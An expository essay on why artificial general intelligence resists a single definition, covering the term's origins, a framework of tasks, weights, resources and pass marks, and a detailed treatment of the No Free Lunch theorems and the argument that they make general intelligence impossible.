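# Why artificial general intelligence is hard to define

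## What a definition of artificial general intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would match or exceed people at most mental work, not only in a speciality such as chess. METR's *AGI*, a short overview by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives roughly this definition as the common one but notes that sources differ. Musser (2026) reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI said AGI may have arrived or become imminent with a model it released on 3 September 2026. Musser adds that AGI arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. Many researchers conclude that the term has no coherent definition.

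### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could do the work of a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or built like a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in this work.

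The term spread through a book on broadly capable AI that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006), which gave the new field its name. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the book's working title in about 2002 was "Real AI", which seemed too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that a very good chess program was "weak", and philosophers used it for the separate claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

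Pennachin and Goertzel's chapter *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* contrasts AGI with "narrow AI", programs specialised for one area such as medical diagnosis, driving or algebra. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction by Wang (2007), another early member of the field, describes the same division as a dispute over the word "AI". AI research began with the goal of building thinking machines but shifted towards special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of those who disagreed with this shift used "AGI" to mean what "AI" had originally meant, and to distinguish it from special-purpose work.

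"General" started out as a contrast with systems confined to one domain, but a system can go beyond one domain and still be far from able to handle every domain. Goertzel concedes that the word is awkward, because no real system will ever be totally general, though he liked its echo of the "g factor", the general factor that psychologists extract from intelligence tests.

### Tasks, learners and inductive bias

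A *task* is a situation that an agent (a person, an animal, a program) might face, together with a rule for scoring how well it does. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes it as a pair, τ = (E, U), where E is the environment that responds to the agent's actions and U turns the record of the whole episode into a number. Changing the scoring rule changes the task, even if the environment stays the same. For example, a chess program that is very good at winning from a given position may be very bad if it is scored on losing quickly from that position.

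A *task distribution* is a set of tasks with a weight on each, saying how much each counts in an overall score. An exam paper with marks beside the questions is a familiar case. If μ(τ) is the weight on task τ and Π(τ, A; B) is the score that agent A gets on it with resources B, the overall score is the weighted average:

G(A) = Σ μ(τ) · Π(τ, A; B), summed over the tasks, with weights that add up to 1.

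A *learner* is a procedure that takes in data and returns predictions or actions for cases it has not yet seen. Suppose the data pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and 3 with 6, and the learner must predict what goes with 4. Most people would guess 8, using the rule 2x, but the rule 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits the three pairs just as well and gives 14. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one guess about unseen cases to another that fits the data equally well. Here it might be a preference for short formulas. A learner needs some such preference to guess at all, but one that helps with some tasks may hurt with others. The No Free Lunch theorems express this mathematically by showing that no learner beats any other on an equal-weight average over all possible problems.

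### Five choices

Suppose someone wants to know whether an office program is an AGI. The definition they use names four equally weighted tasks: translating a letter, balancing a set of accounts, writing a short piece of code and reading a floor plan. The pass mark is an average of 70 out of 100, about what an ordinary office worker would get. The program has an hour per task, with a calculator and web search, and it must already be able to do the work. It scores 90, 80, 85 and 45, an average of 75, so it is an AGI under this definition.

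Each row below alters one setting and leaves the others alone.

| Setting altered | New setting | Score | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As above | 75, pass mark 70 | Yes |
| Which tasks count | Add mending a leaking tap (score 0), all five tasks counting equally | 60, pass mark 70 | No |
| How much each counts | The floor plan counts for half, the other three for a sixth each | 65, pass mark 70 | No |
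| Level of performance | Pass mark rises to that of a skilled professional | 75, pass mark 80 | No |
| Resources | No calculator or search, so the accounts score falls to 40 | 65, pass mark 70 | No |
| Doing or learning | A copy with no training on the four tasks gets twenty worked examples of each | 50, pass mark 70 | No |

Four tasks would convince nobody, of course, but the arithmetic is no different with ten thousand.

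Existing definitions differ on every one of these settings. On the choice of tasks, Gubrud's definition covers running a mine, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (2025) excludes physical work. Wang lists four readings of "general": the system can solve all problems, all problems that people can solve, or all problems that a computer can solve, or it can at least attempt every problem it can represent. Critics often attack the first reading, which, according to Wang, no AGI researcher has ever proposed.

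Weights are easier to overlook, because a bare list of tasks seems to have none. In practice the items usually count equally, so the result depends on how someone divides the list. Splitting "translating a letter" into French, German and Spanish letters, with a score of 90 on each, raises the office program's average from 75 to 80, which is enough for the professional pass mark. *A Definition of AGI* gives ten broad abilities 10 per cent each and acknowledges that other weightings could be reasonable. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists how to sample generality among the problems that existing proposals leave unsolved.

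The level of performance is separate from breadth, though discussions of AGI often blend the two. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. "Human level" does not specify the level either. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) identifies three unstated parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A definition must also settle whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. An average allows this, but Majumdar's breadth condition does not, because it requires the agent to score at least θ on all but a small share δ of the total weight. The office program reaches 70 on three-quarters of the weight, so it passes if δ is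 a quarter and fails if δ is a tenth.

Majumdar's resource budget has five parts: computation, memory, number of samples, time and the use of outside tools. Some researchers care a great deal about the number of samples. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet. Anyone who agrees would include a limit on data in the definition, but someone who only wants to know which jobs a system can take over has no reason to.

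The remaining choice is whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. Wang quotes a 2007 statement, written with Goertzel, that an AGI need not solve every kind of problem but "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Because this definition concerns the ability to learn, a newly built system that can do nothing yet might satisfy it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) prefers definitions of this sort because they include their own measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, whereas definitions based on performance lead to an ever-growing number of benchmarks. This is an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems, because "can learn it" has no content until someone specifies how many examples and how much time the system gets. Speed of adaptation also has to be averaged over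 some set of tasks, so a definition based on learning still has to settle the first four choices.

Wording can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large expert survey whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap is the time needed to put machines to work, which a definition may include or leave out.

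### Four complaints

Critics say that AGI is impossible, that the term is undefined, that its meaning depends on someone's choice of tasks and standards, and that AGI is a misleading goal. They often switch between these objections without saying so. Wang and Goertzel were already separating such objections after a 2006 workshop. Their list of doubts to answer included "AGI is impossible", "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and "AGI is nothing but hype".

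The boldest criticism of AGI is that it is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends this claim against two replies. The first is that brains are physical systems, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. The second is that rising benchmark scores show general ability arriving bit by bit. Settling the dispute requires facts about computation, brains and what benchmarks measure. It also requires a definition of AGI, because nobody can show that something is impossible without saying what it is. A critic who calls AGI both meaningless and impossible therefore needs to reconcile the two claims, by taking the proposed meanings one at a time and arguing that each describes something either impossible or trivial.

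The claim that the term is undefined rests on how people use it. Hanna and Bender (2025) write in *The Myth of AGI* that it "famously lacks a precise meaning". Their examples include the OpenAI charter's phrase about economically valuable work, Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he has no one-sentence definition, and a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. These examples show that the term has several senses, but not that every sense is unclear. The profit threshold may be a poor definition of intelligence, but an accountant could apply it, and Hanna and Bender themselves describe it as much better defined than the rest. A stronger case would go through the main definitions and identify which of the five settings each one leaves unspecified.

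Majumdar argues that AGI is relative, because whether an agent qualifies depends on the distribution of tasks used to test it. In the central proof, an agent scores higher on one task than on another, and the pass mark is set between the two scores. The agent passes under a distribution that puts all its weight on the first task and fails under one that puts all its weight on the second, so "is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone names the distribution. This seems right, although a distribution with only one task does not test generality. Another of Majumdar's theorems allows distributions of any breadth. If a definition tolerates failure on 5 per cent of the weight, and there is any task the agent fails, then moving 6 per cent of the weight onto that task makes the agent fail overall. Majumdar describes the shifts that do this as arbitrarily small, which overstates the theorem.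 The shift has to use up the agent's margin, so tiny changes threaten only an agent that was already close to the limit.

Being relative to a choice is not much of an objection to a definition, since physicists measure speed even though its value depends on the frame of reference. The objection is stronger if *reasonable* choices give different verdicts on real systems, and there is some evidence that they do. Aguilera Briones checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family could not give an answer without data on machines replacing workers. This was one author's scoring of sources from 2024 and 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the particular verdicts may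 not hold. The disagreement between families is harder to dismiss, because they measure different things.

Whether AGI is a *misleading goal* is a question about research communities and their incentives. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which a shared word hides disagreement about aims. Another is "generality debt", the habit of relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Under that heading they count eight notions of generality in machine learning. They also point to the pursuit of benchmark records, which brings money and reputation even when the scores are a poor guide to performance in use.

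A sharper definition would end the illusion of consensus but leave many of the other problems unsolved. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to OpenAI's economic definition because it puts economic value first, and measuring that value more exactly would not answer their objection. They also don't think vagueness alone disqualifies a goal. If the field does want a single unifying goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings".

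## What the No Free Lunch theorems prove

Critics who think AGI is impossible often appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s. The theorems include a result about learners and a matching one about search, which means finding the best of many options. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, traces the idea behind them to David Hume's doubts about whether past experience can justify predictions. The mathematics is short, and Toussaint (2024), in the university lecture *No Free Lunch*, calls the result "an almost trivial theorem" and says the difficulty lies in interpreting it.

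### A case small enough to check

Suppose a learner has to sort objects into "yes" and "no" using three features, each present (1) or absent (0). There are 2³ = 8 possible objects, from 000 to 111. A labelling gives every object a yes or a no, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings, one of which is correct. The learner sees the correct labels of 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100 and has to predict the labels of 101, 110 and 111.

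Whatever the five labels are, exactly eight of the 256 labellings agree with them, one for each way of choosing the other three. Here is how two different predictions perform on those eight labellings.

| Correct labels of 101, 110, 111 | Right answers from "yes, yes, yes" | Right answers from "yes, no, yes" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 3 | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no, yes | 2 | 3 |
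| yes, no, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 1 | 0 |
| no, no, yes | 1 | 2 |
| no, no, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other prediction also averages 1.5 out of 3, or 50 per cent. For each unseen object, four of the eight completions have a yes and four have a no, so either guess is right half the time. This holds for each of the 32 possible labellings of the five seen objects, so it holds over all 256 labellings.

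Feedback after each prediction does not change the result. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing how it was on any earlier mornings. There are 128 possible prediction rules and eight possible histories. Every rule gets all three predictions right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories, and none right in one history.

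Now suppose that only four of the 256 labellings are possible: all yes, all no, yes exactly when the first feature is present, and yes exactly when it is absent. In all four, objects that match on the first feature have the same label, so the label of 100 determines the labels of 101, 110 and 111. A learner that copies the label of 100 to the other three (the "copier") is always right, while one that predicts the opposite label (the "contrarian") is always wrong. A learner that ignores the data and always answers yes is right 50 per cent of the time on average.

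Over all 256 labellings the copier averages 50 per cent. Since it scores 100 per cent on the four, it must average 49.2 per cent on the other 252, slightly worse than chance. The contrarian averages 50.8 per cent there. The copier's inductive bias therefore lowers its accuracy on the other 252, as the theorem requires, but only by an average of less than one percentage point, and those labellings have nothing in common.

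### The theorem for learning

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, and Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved the general result. Take any finite set of inputs with two possible labels, any learner A, and any number of training examples too small to cover all the inputs. Then

average over all labellings of (A's error rate on unseen inputs) = 1/2.

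The result also covers noisy cases, in which each input has some probability of being labeled yes instead of a fixed label. Equal weighting then means that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Schaffer called the result a conservation law, because better-than-chance performance in some situations is offset by an equal amount of worse-than-chance performance in others. An online explainer, *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, compares equal weighting to rolling a die separately for each input, so that knowing the first two rolls tells you nothing about the third.

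The theorem holds when predictions are scored simply as right or wrong, but Wolpert (1995) noted that under some other scoring rules, one can tell in advance that some learners will do better on average than others. With squared error, for example, a learner that always answers 0.5 has an error of 0.25 each time. A learner that always answers 0 or 1 has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so its average error is 0.5, even though neither learner has learned anything.

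Only unseen inputs count, because otherwise a learner could score higher just by memorising. If the score in the three-feature case covered all eight objects, a learner that memorised the five labels and guessed the rest would average 81 per cent, against 50 per cent for one that always answered yes. That gap comes from repeating the training data, which is not what people usually want from learning.

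Most of learning theory counts all inputs when measuring error, while the No Free Lunch theorems count only those outside the training data. Learning theory also includes proofs that some learners are better than others, which seems to contradict the theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the different ways of counting cannot fully explain this apparent contradiction. With 40 yes/no features, all inputs equally likely and fewer than a million training examples, the two error rates differ on average by less than about one in a million, because a new input is almost never one from the training data.

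Their own explanation is that the proofs compare a learner with a given set of candidate rules. Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate rules and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on 100,000 random examples. Its expected error is then at most about 0.6 percentage points above that of the best candidate. A learner that picks the rule with the *most* mistakes has an expected error within the same margin of the worst candidate's. If all labellings have equal weight, though, the best and worst candidates are both expected to have error rates near 50 per cent, and the two learners tie even though both guarantees hold.

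### The theorem for search

In search, the aim is to find a good option without checking all of them. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, represent a search problem as a function f that gives each of a finite set of options a value, such as the cost of each possible design. A search method picks an option, sees its value, and uses everything it has seen so far to pick the next. Their theorem is that for any two methods a and b, any number of steps m and any sequence of values v,

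Σ P(v | f, m, a) = Σ P(v | f, m, b), summed over all functions f,

where P(v | f, m, a) is the probability that method a meets exactly the values v in its first m steps on f. Any score that depends only on those values, such as the lowest cost found, therefore has the same average for every method.

Hill-descending is a natural way to look for low values: check some neighbouring points and move in whichever direction goes down. Hill-ascending moves in whichever direction goes up. Suppose both methods are used to look for low values among four positions in a row, each with a whole-number height from 0 to 9, which makes 10,000 possible landscapes. Both check positions 2 and 3 and find heights 7 and 4. The ground falls to the right, so the descending method tries position 4 next and the ascending method tries position 1. Of the possible landscapes, 100 fit what they have seen, and at both position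 4 and position 1, each height from 0 to 9 occurs in ten of them. The next height therefore averages 4.5 across those landscapes for both methods.

The general proof repeats this step. The functions divide equally among the possible values at whichever option a method tries first. Those that match the values found so far divide equally again at whichever new option it tries next. With k possible values and n options, a method that uses no randomness therefore finds a given sequence of m values on exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions, however it chooses which options to try. In the example, this is 10⁴⁻² = 100.

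The step works only if the method always moves to a new option. A method that revisited old ones would see fewer values and do worse. Many real search methods do revisit options, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations. They also leave out computing time, so two methods can tie even if one takes a thousand times longer to decide where to look.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the average length of a search under these conditions. If n of N options are good enough, every method needs an average of (N + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations to find one. If there are a million options and only one is good enough, that is about 500,000 evaluations.

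Two methods with the same average performance can still differ in how often they beat each other and by how much. Wolpert and Macready construct a pair in which the first method beats the second by a wide margin on at least one function, while the second never beats the first by as much. The second makes up the difference by winning narrowly on a larger number of functions. Wolpert and Macready say that very little is known about how common such pairs are.

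### Performance as a match between method and problems

Both theorems are special cases of a formula that allows any weights at all. Let P(f) be the probability that f is the problem at hand, and let s(A, f) be method A's expected score on it. Then

expected score of A = Σ P(f) · s(A, f), summed over all f.

This is the weighted average that defined an overall score G(A) earlier, with functions as the tasks and P(f) as the weights. Mathematicians call such a sum the inner product of the list of scores, which depends only on the method, and the list of weights, which depends only on the world. Wolpert concludes that a method does well to the extent that the two lists are aligned.

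In the three-feature case, if half of the weight goes on the four special labellings and the other half is spread evenly over all 256, the copier averages ½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 75 per cent and the contrarian averages 25 per cent. The gap between them grows as the four get more weight, and disappears when all the weight is spread evenly.

Wolpert and Macready also describe this geometrically. They treat each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per function. The arrow for equal weights lies along the diagonal, and every method's arrow extends the same distance along it. Unequal weights tilt the weights' arrow towards some methods' arrows and away from others. Their practical example is the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Years of research have produced methods aligned with the instances researchers care about.

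Pointing out that real problems are not equally common is not enough to justify a method, because unequal weights might favour the contrarian. Wolpert supports this with a further theorem, which shows that all methods tie again when averaged evenly over all possible choices of P(f). Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the equal weighting up a level, since nobody has shown why every choice of P(f) should count equally. They think that Wolpert has to justify equal weights, and that critics do not have to disprove them. They seem right that equal weighting is an assumption like any other and not a neutral starting point. But this does not undermine Wolpert's more modest claim that to justify a method, one has to say *which* problems are more common and why the method suits them.

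### Cross-validation and its opposite

One of Wolpert's examples concerns cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learners. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each candidate learner on the rest, and checks how well it predicts the part held back. After repeating this with different parts, the researcher picks the learner with the fewest errors. *Anti*-cross-validation is the same procedure, except that the researcher picks the learner with the most errors.

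With a fixed list of candidates, cross-validation and anti-cross-validation each turn data into predictions, so both are learners and the theorem applies to them. Suppose the candidates are "always yes" and "always no", and the five seen labels are four yeses and a no. Cross-validation picks "always yes" and anti-cross-validation picks "always no". Averaged over the eight possible labellings of the three unseen cases, each predicts half the labels correctly. In general, across all possible labellings, the total margin by which anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation equals the total margin by which it loses.

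Hardly any scientist would accept anti-cross-validation, and Wolpert agrees that it is difficult to construct cases where it beats cross-validation. He argues that the preference for cross-validation must reflect some assumption about which problems are common, and that nobody has managed to write this assumption down. Researchers who disagree about whether to prefer smooth functions or short formulas still agree on testing with held-out data.

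Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that cross-validation can be defended further. If the examples are drawn at random from a fixed source, and the number of candidates does not grow too fast with the amount of data, cross-validation eventually selects the best candidate and anti-cross-validation the worst. This justifies using cross-validation when there is reason to think that at least one candidate is good. The argument does not supply that reason, so the choice of candidates must be justified separately.

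### A different theorem with the same name

A standard 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David uses the name "No Free Lunch" for a theorem with a different conclusion. It says that every learner fails on some task on which another learner succeeds. In the version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald give, any learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs has an expected error of at least a quarter, counting all inputs, on some task that another learner performs without error.

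The proof uses the same averaging argument. It treats all inputs as equally likely, and at least half of them are unseen. Averaged over all possible labellings, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its average error is at least a quarter. There must therefore be some labelling on which its error is at least a quarter. Another learner that always outputs that labelling, whatever the data, would make no errors on it.

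Here equal weighting is only a step in the proof, and weights do not appear in the conclusion. This makes the conclusion harder to dispute than the claim that all learners tie, but also weaker, because one learner could still beat another on nearly every task.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls results of this kind "absolute" and those that depend on weights "measure-relative". Belot quotes an early absolute argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about machines that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any such machine T, one can build a sequence by always choosing the digit that T does not predict, so T is wrong at every step. But the sequence follows a definite rule, so another machine can predict it along with everything T can predict. This new machine is strictly better than T, but the same construction gives a sequence that the new machine gets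 wrong. Learners in this setting are therefore not all equal, but there is no best one because every learner can be improved on.

Belot also shows that a method fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. If a method gets every digit of a sequence right from some point on, then the method and the finite stretch before that point determine the whole sequence. There are only as many finite stretches as there are whole numbers, while infinite sequences of 0s and 1s form a strictly larger infinity.

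### When all methods tie

All search methods tie if every possible function gets equal weight, but they can also tie under other conditions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that when the functions in a class get equal weight, all search methods tie if and only if the class is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling which inputs get which values in any of its functions always gives a function in the class.

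Igel and Toussaint illustrate this with functions that give each of the four inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 a value of 0 or 1. The four functions with a single 1 form a closed class, because shuffling only moves the 1. Every method needs 2.5 tries on average to find the 1. Adding the function with a 1 at both 00 and 01 makes the class no longer closed, because swapping 01 and 10 gives a function that is not in it. They also extend the condition to unequal weights, where methods tie exactly when functions that are shuffles of each other have the same weight.

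Learning needs a different condition from search. In the class with a single 1, no search method has an advantage, but a learner that has seen three 0s can be certain that the last value is 1. All learners tie only if each unseen label is equally likely to be yes or no, given the labels already seen. Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's law but argue that it is relevant only in a "uniformly random universe". The mathematics doesn't establish whether the real world is like that.

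Closed classes are extremely rare. With three features and yes/no labels, a closed class must contain, for each number of yeses, either all the labellings with that number or none of them. The number of yeses runs from 0 to 8, so there are nine such choices. This gives 2⁹ − 1 = 511 closed classes, not counting the empty one, out of about 10⁷⁷ classes in total. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, put the closed fraction at about 10⁻⁷⁴, and it shrinks very quickly as the number of inputs grows.

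This figure is less informative than it looks. A class picked at random contains about half of the 256 labellings, with no pattern to which ones are included. It is almost certainly not closed, but most methods would still perform almost equally well on it. Igel and Toussaint point out that breaking the condition guarantees only a "free appetizer", meaning that methods differ under some way of scoring, perhaps by very little.

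Their argument from structure is stronger. If the most that neighbouring values can differ is less than the full range of values, the class cannot be closed under shuffling. Suppose that neighbours in the row of four heights never differ by more than 3. The landscape 0, 3, 6, 9 is allowed, but its shuffle 0, 9, 3, 6 is not. If the heights at positions 2 and 3 are 7 and 4, position 4 must lie between 1 and 7, and position 1 between 4 and 9. The descending method checks position 4 next and finds an average height of 4, while the ascending method checks position 1 and finds an average of 6.5. A class that excludes functions with the greatest possible number of local low points is not closed either.

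All of this assumes a finite number of options. In *Continuous lunches are free!*, Auger and Teytaud (2007) examined infinite domains. For options that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, they proved that the natural extension of the theorem fails, although some non-trivial weightings still make all methods tie. On a continuous domain, such as all points on a line, a tie would require the value at each point to be independent of the value at every other point, however close. As Toussaint explains their result, no properly defined probability distribution over functions has this property, so nearby values always carry some information about each other.

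This probably matters little in practice. Wolpert and Macready observe that digital computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so any search on a computer is finite anyway. Toussaint adds that the theorem's main point still holds on a continuous domain if values are independent except at very short distances, because a method that never samples close to its earlier points still has no information about the values it will find.

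## The argument from No Free Lunch to the impossibility of general intelligence

The argument from these theorems to the impossibility of AGI has three premises:

1. A general intelligence would do well on all possible problems.
2. Averaged over all possible problems, every method does only as well as random guessing.
3. A method that does only as well as random guessing does not do well.

The premises imply that general intelligence cannot exist, as long as "all possible problems" means the same thing throughout. The theorems prove the claim about averages if every problem has equal weight and each prediction counts only as right or wrong. Nobody disputes that random guessing is poor performance. The definition of general intelligence in the first premise is still open to dispute, and the people who have made the argument rely on it to very different degrees.

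### Versions of the argument

Edmonds (2008), in *The social embedding of intelligence*, argued that learning is an essential part of intelligence and "hence that a universal intelligence is impossible". This inference needs a premise about the limits of learning, which the No Free Lunch theorems could supply. Edmonds used the conclusion to defend the Turing Test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, as a suitable test of one kind of intelligence. Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, likewise describe it as a test of human intelligence, not of "any putative general intelligence".

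The AI researcher François Chollet made the argument more directly in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that "we know this for a fact" from the theorem. MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes the passage and answers it at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was blunter. He called the theorem trivial and its use as a guide to the limits of AI "not a promising sign".

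Hoel (2017), in *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, does not rely on the theorem itself, because it covers every possible problem regardless of how likely each one is. Hoel treats the theorem as one example of a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that adapting a system to some problems makes it worse at others, which also applies to evolution and engineering.

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, said on the podcast *The Inside View* that the theorem rules out a system that is good at literally everything, but acknowledged that "everything" includes bizarre tasks nobody needs. He had no proof that one system couldn't do all the tasks people might want done, including economically valuable ones, but he doubted that it could. As an example of a combination no single system would manage, he gave protein folding, managing traffic, manufacturing new materials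 and chatting about a family visit.

The most recent version of the argument is in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv. They use the theorem to argue that AGI is infeasible if it is defined to cover anything computable. They also reject definitions based on human abilities because, they say, those abilities are not truly general, so the label is inconsistent. Only the first objection is an impossibility argument, since the second is to the word "general" and would stand even if someone built a system with human abilities.

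### People would fail the same test

Suppose a person takes the learner's place in the three-feature case, sees the five labels and guesses the other three. Averaged over all 256 labellings, the person's guesses are right half the time, which is no better than flipping a coin. If this result rules out general intelligence in machines, it also rules it out in people.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people lack general intelligence in this sense. But anyone who accepts this can't use the argument to separate machines from people. A machine that could do all the mental work people do would lack general intelligence only in the sense that people lack it, and most definitions would count that machine as an AGI. Richards said that humans prove their own level of generality is possible, and that a somewhat more general machine might be possible too.

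The counting argument applies to people as well as algorithms, because it does not depend on how a guess is made. A hunch does no better on average than a formula. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that the theorems concern formal rules that fix a conclusion for any given data, and that everyday human reasoning may not work like this. That difference gives people little advantage, because they can beat the average only if they know something about which labellings are likely, and a machine could have the same knowledge.

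The same reasoning would imply that evolution cannot produce intelligent creatures. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, imagine an infinite population in which each creature computes a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same set of numbers. Each day, the creatures are tested on one number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. The first three tests are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the survivors passes a test on a new number on the fourth day, the same proportion as without selection.

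Evolution has produced animals that cope with new situations, so it cannot have started from anything like an equal mix of all functions. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules form simple computing mechanisms more easily than complicated ones, which would make simple functions more common from the beginning.

### Doing well on very many problems

If "doing well on all problems" means getting every one right, no theorem is needed to show that it is impossible. In the three-feature case, eight different labellings fit the data, so a set of predictions can be completely right for at most one of them. An intelligence that had to be the best at everything would face a similar difficulty, because for every labelling there is some learner that simply outputs it.

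*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the theorems uninteresting as they stand, because an intelligence only has to do well in almost all environments, or most of them. But even this weaker requirement can be out of reach if all environments count equally. Suppose there are 100 unseen objects, and doing well means labelling at least 60 correctly. Whatever a learner predicts, it meets this standard on slightly less than 3 per cent of the possible labellings.

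But 3 per cent of the possible labellings is still about 3.6 × 10²⁸. Every learner therefore does well on an enormous number of problems, and learners differ only in which problems these are. The theorem allows one learner to do well on nearly all the problems that people care about while another does well only on noise. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, likewise argues that an AGI has to perform well only in our universe, which is far from random.

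The essay that dismissed the theorems also raises the possibility that a stronger theorem might show that broad competence is very hard to produce even in realistic environments. Such a theorem would be a serious argument against the possibility of AGI, but it would need assumptions about which environments are realistic, which the No Free Lunch theorems lack.

### Specialists gain nothing from a tie

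Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the theorem in support of specialization, since an algorithm does well by fitting its target problem. But a method can fit a broad class of problems, and if all methods have the same average performance across all possible problems, specialists do no better on average than generalists.

In the three-feature case, the learner that always answers yes is a kind of specialist, perfect on two of the four special labellings and completely wrong on the other two. The copier is perfect on all four, and its average accuracy on the remaining labellings is less than one percentage point below the specialist's.

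MIRI makes the same point with predictions about a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another follows Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, for example, this is 5/6. If the coin really lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the fixed predictor is ideal, but Laplace's rule does about equally well after a couple of hundred tosses. If the coin lands heads 7 per cent of the time, Laplace's rule adapts and the fixed predictor never does. Neither of them can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon notice.

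MIRI concludes that one can roughly order predictors from less to more general by how wide a range of realistic environments they handle. The more general ones need not do much worse than the others when there is nothing to learn. For example, after 100 tosses of a fair coin, Laplace's rule will usually put the probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. MIRI acknowledges that the ordering depends on what counts as realistic, since spotting patterns would be useless in a universe where they broke as often as they continued.

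### From all tasks to useful tasks

Richards's claim about useful tasks is more interesting than the claim about all tasks, but the theorem does not support it. The argument would also need the premises that getting better at some useful tasks makes a system worse at others, and that this loss is large enough to keep the system below whatever standard the definition sets. The theorem guarantees only that the losses fall somewhere among all possible problems, and the copier's losses fell on labellings that nobody had any reason to care about.

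Richards also offered experimental evidence. He said that large language models transfer what they learn to related tasks, but that nobody had convincingly shown transfer to any task one might want. He cited Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system trained on many kinds of task, which benefited more from training on related tasks than from training on all of them. That is to be expected if the amount of training is fixed, because relevant examples are more useful than irrelevant ones. It does not show how well a system could do with more training of both kinds.

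In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes agrees that folding proteins, directing traffic and producing chemicals seem to have no expertise in common. But working out what kind of system would solve each problem, and then building it, may take much the same skill. Byrnes imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann 30 years, the relevant literature and a computing cluster, and asking him for a program that predicts protein structures. It seems at least possible that he would succeed, and that he could also build a robot traffic guard or a chemical factory. An AI with this skill that did not know how to fold proteins could download AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, or try to invent it.

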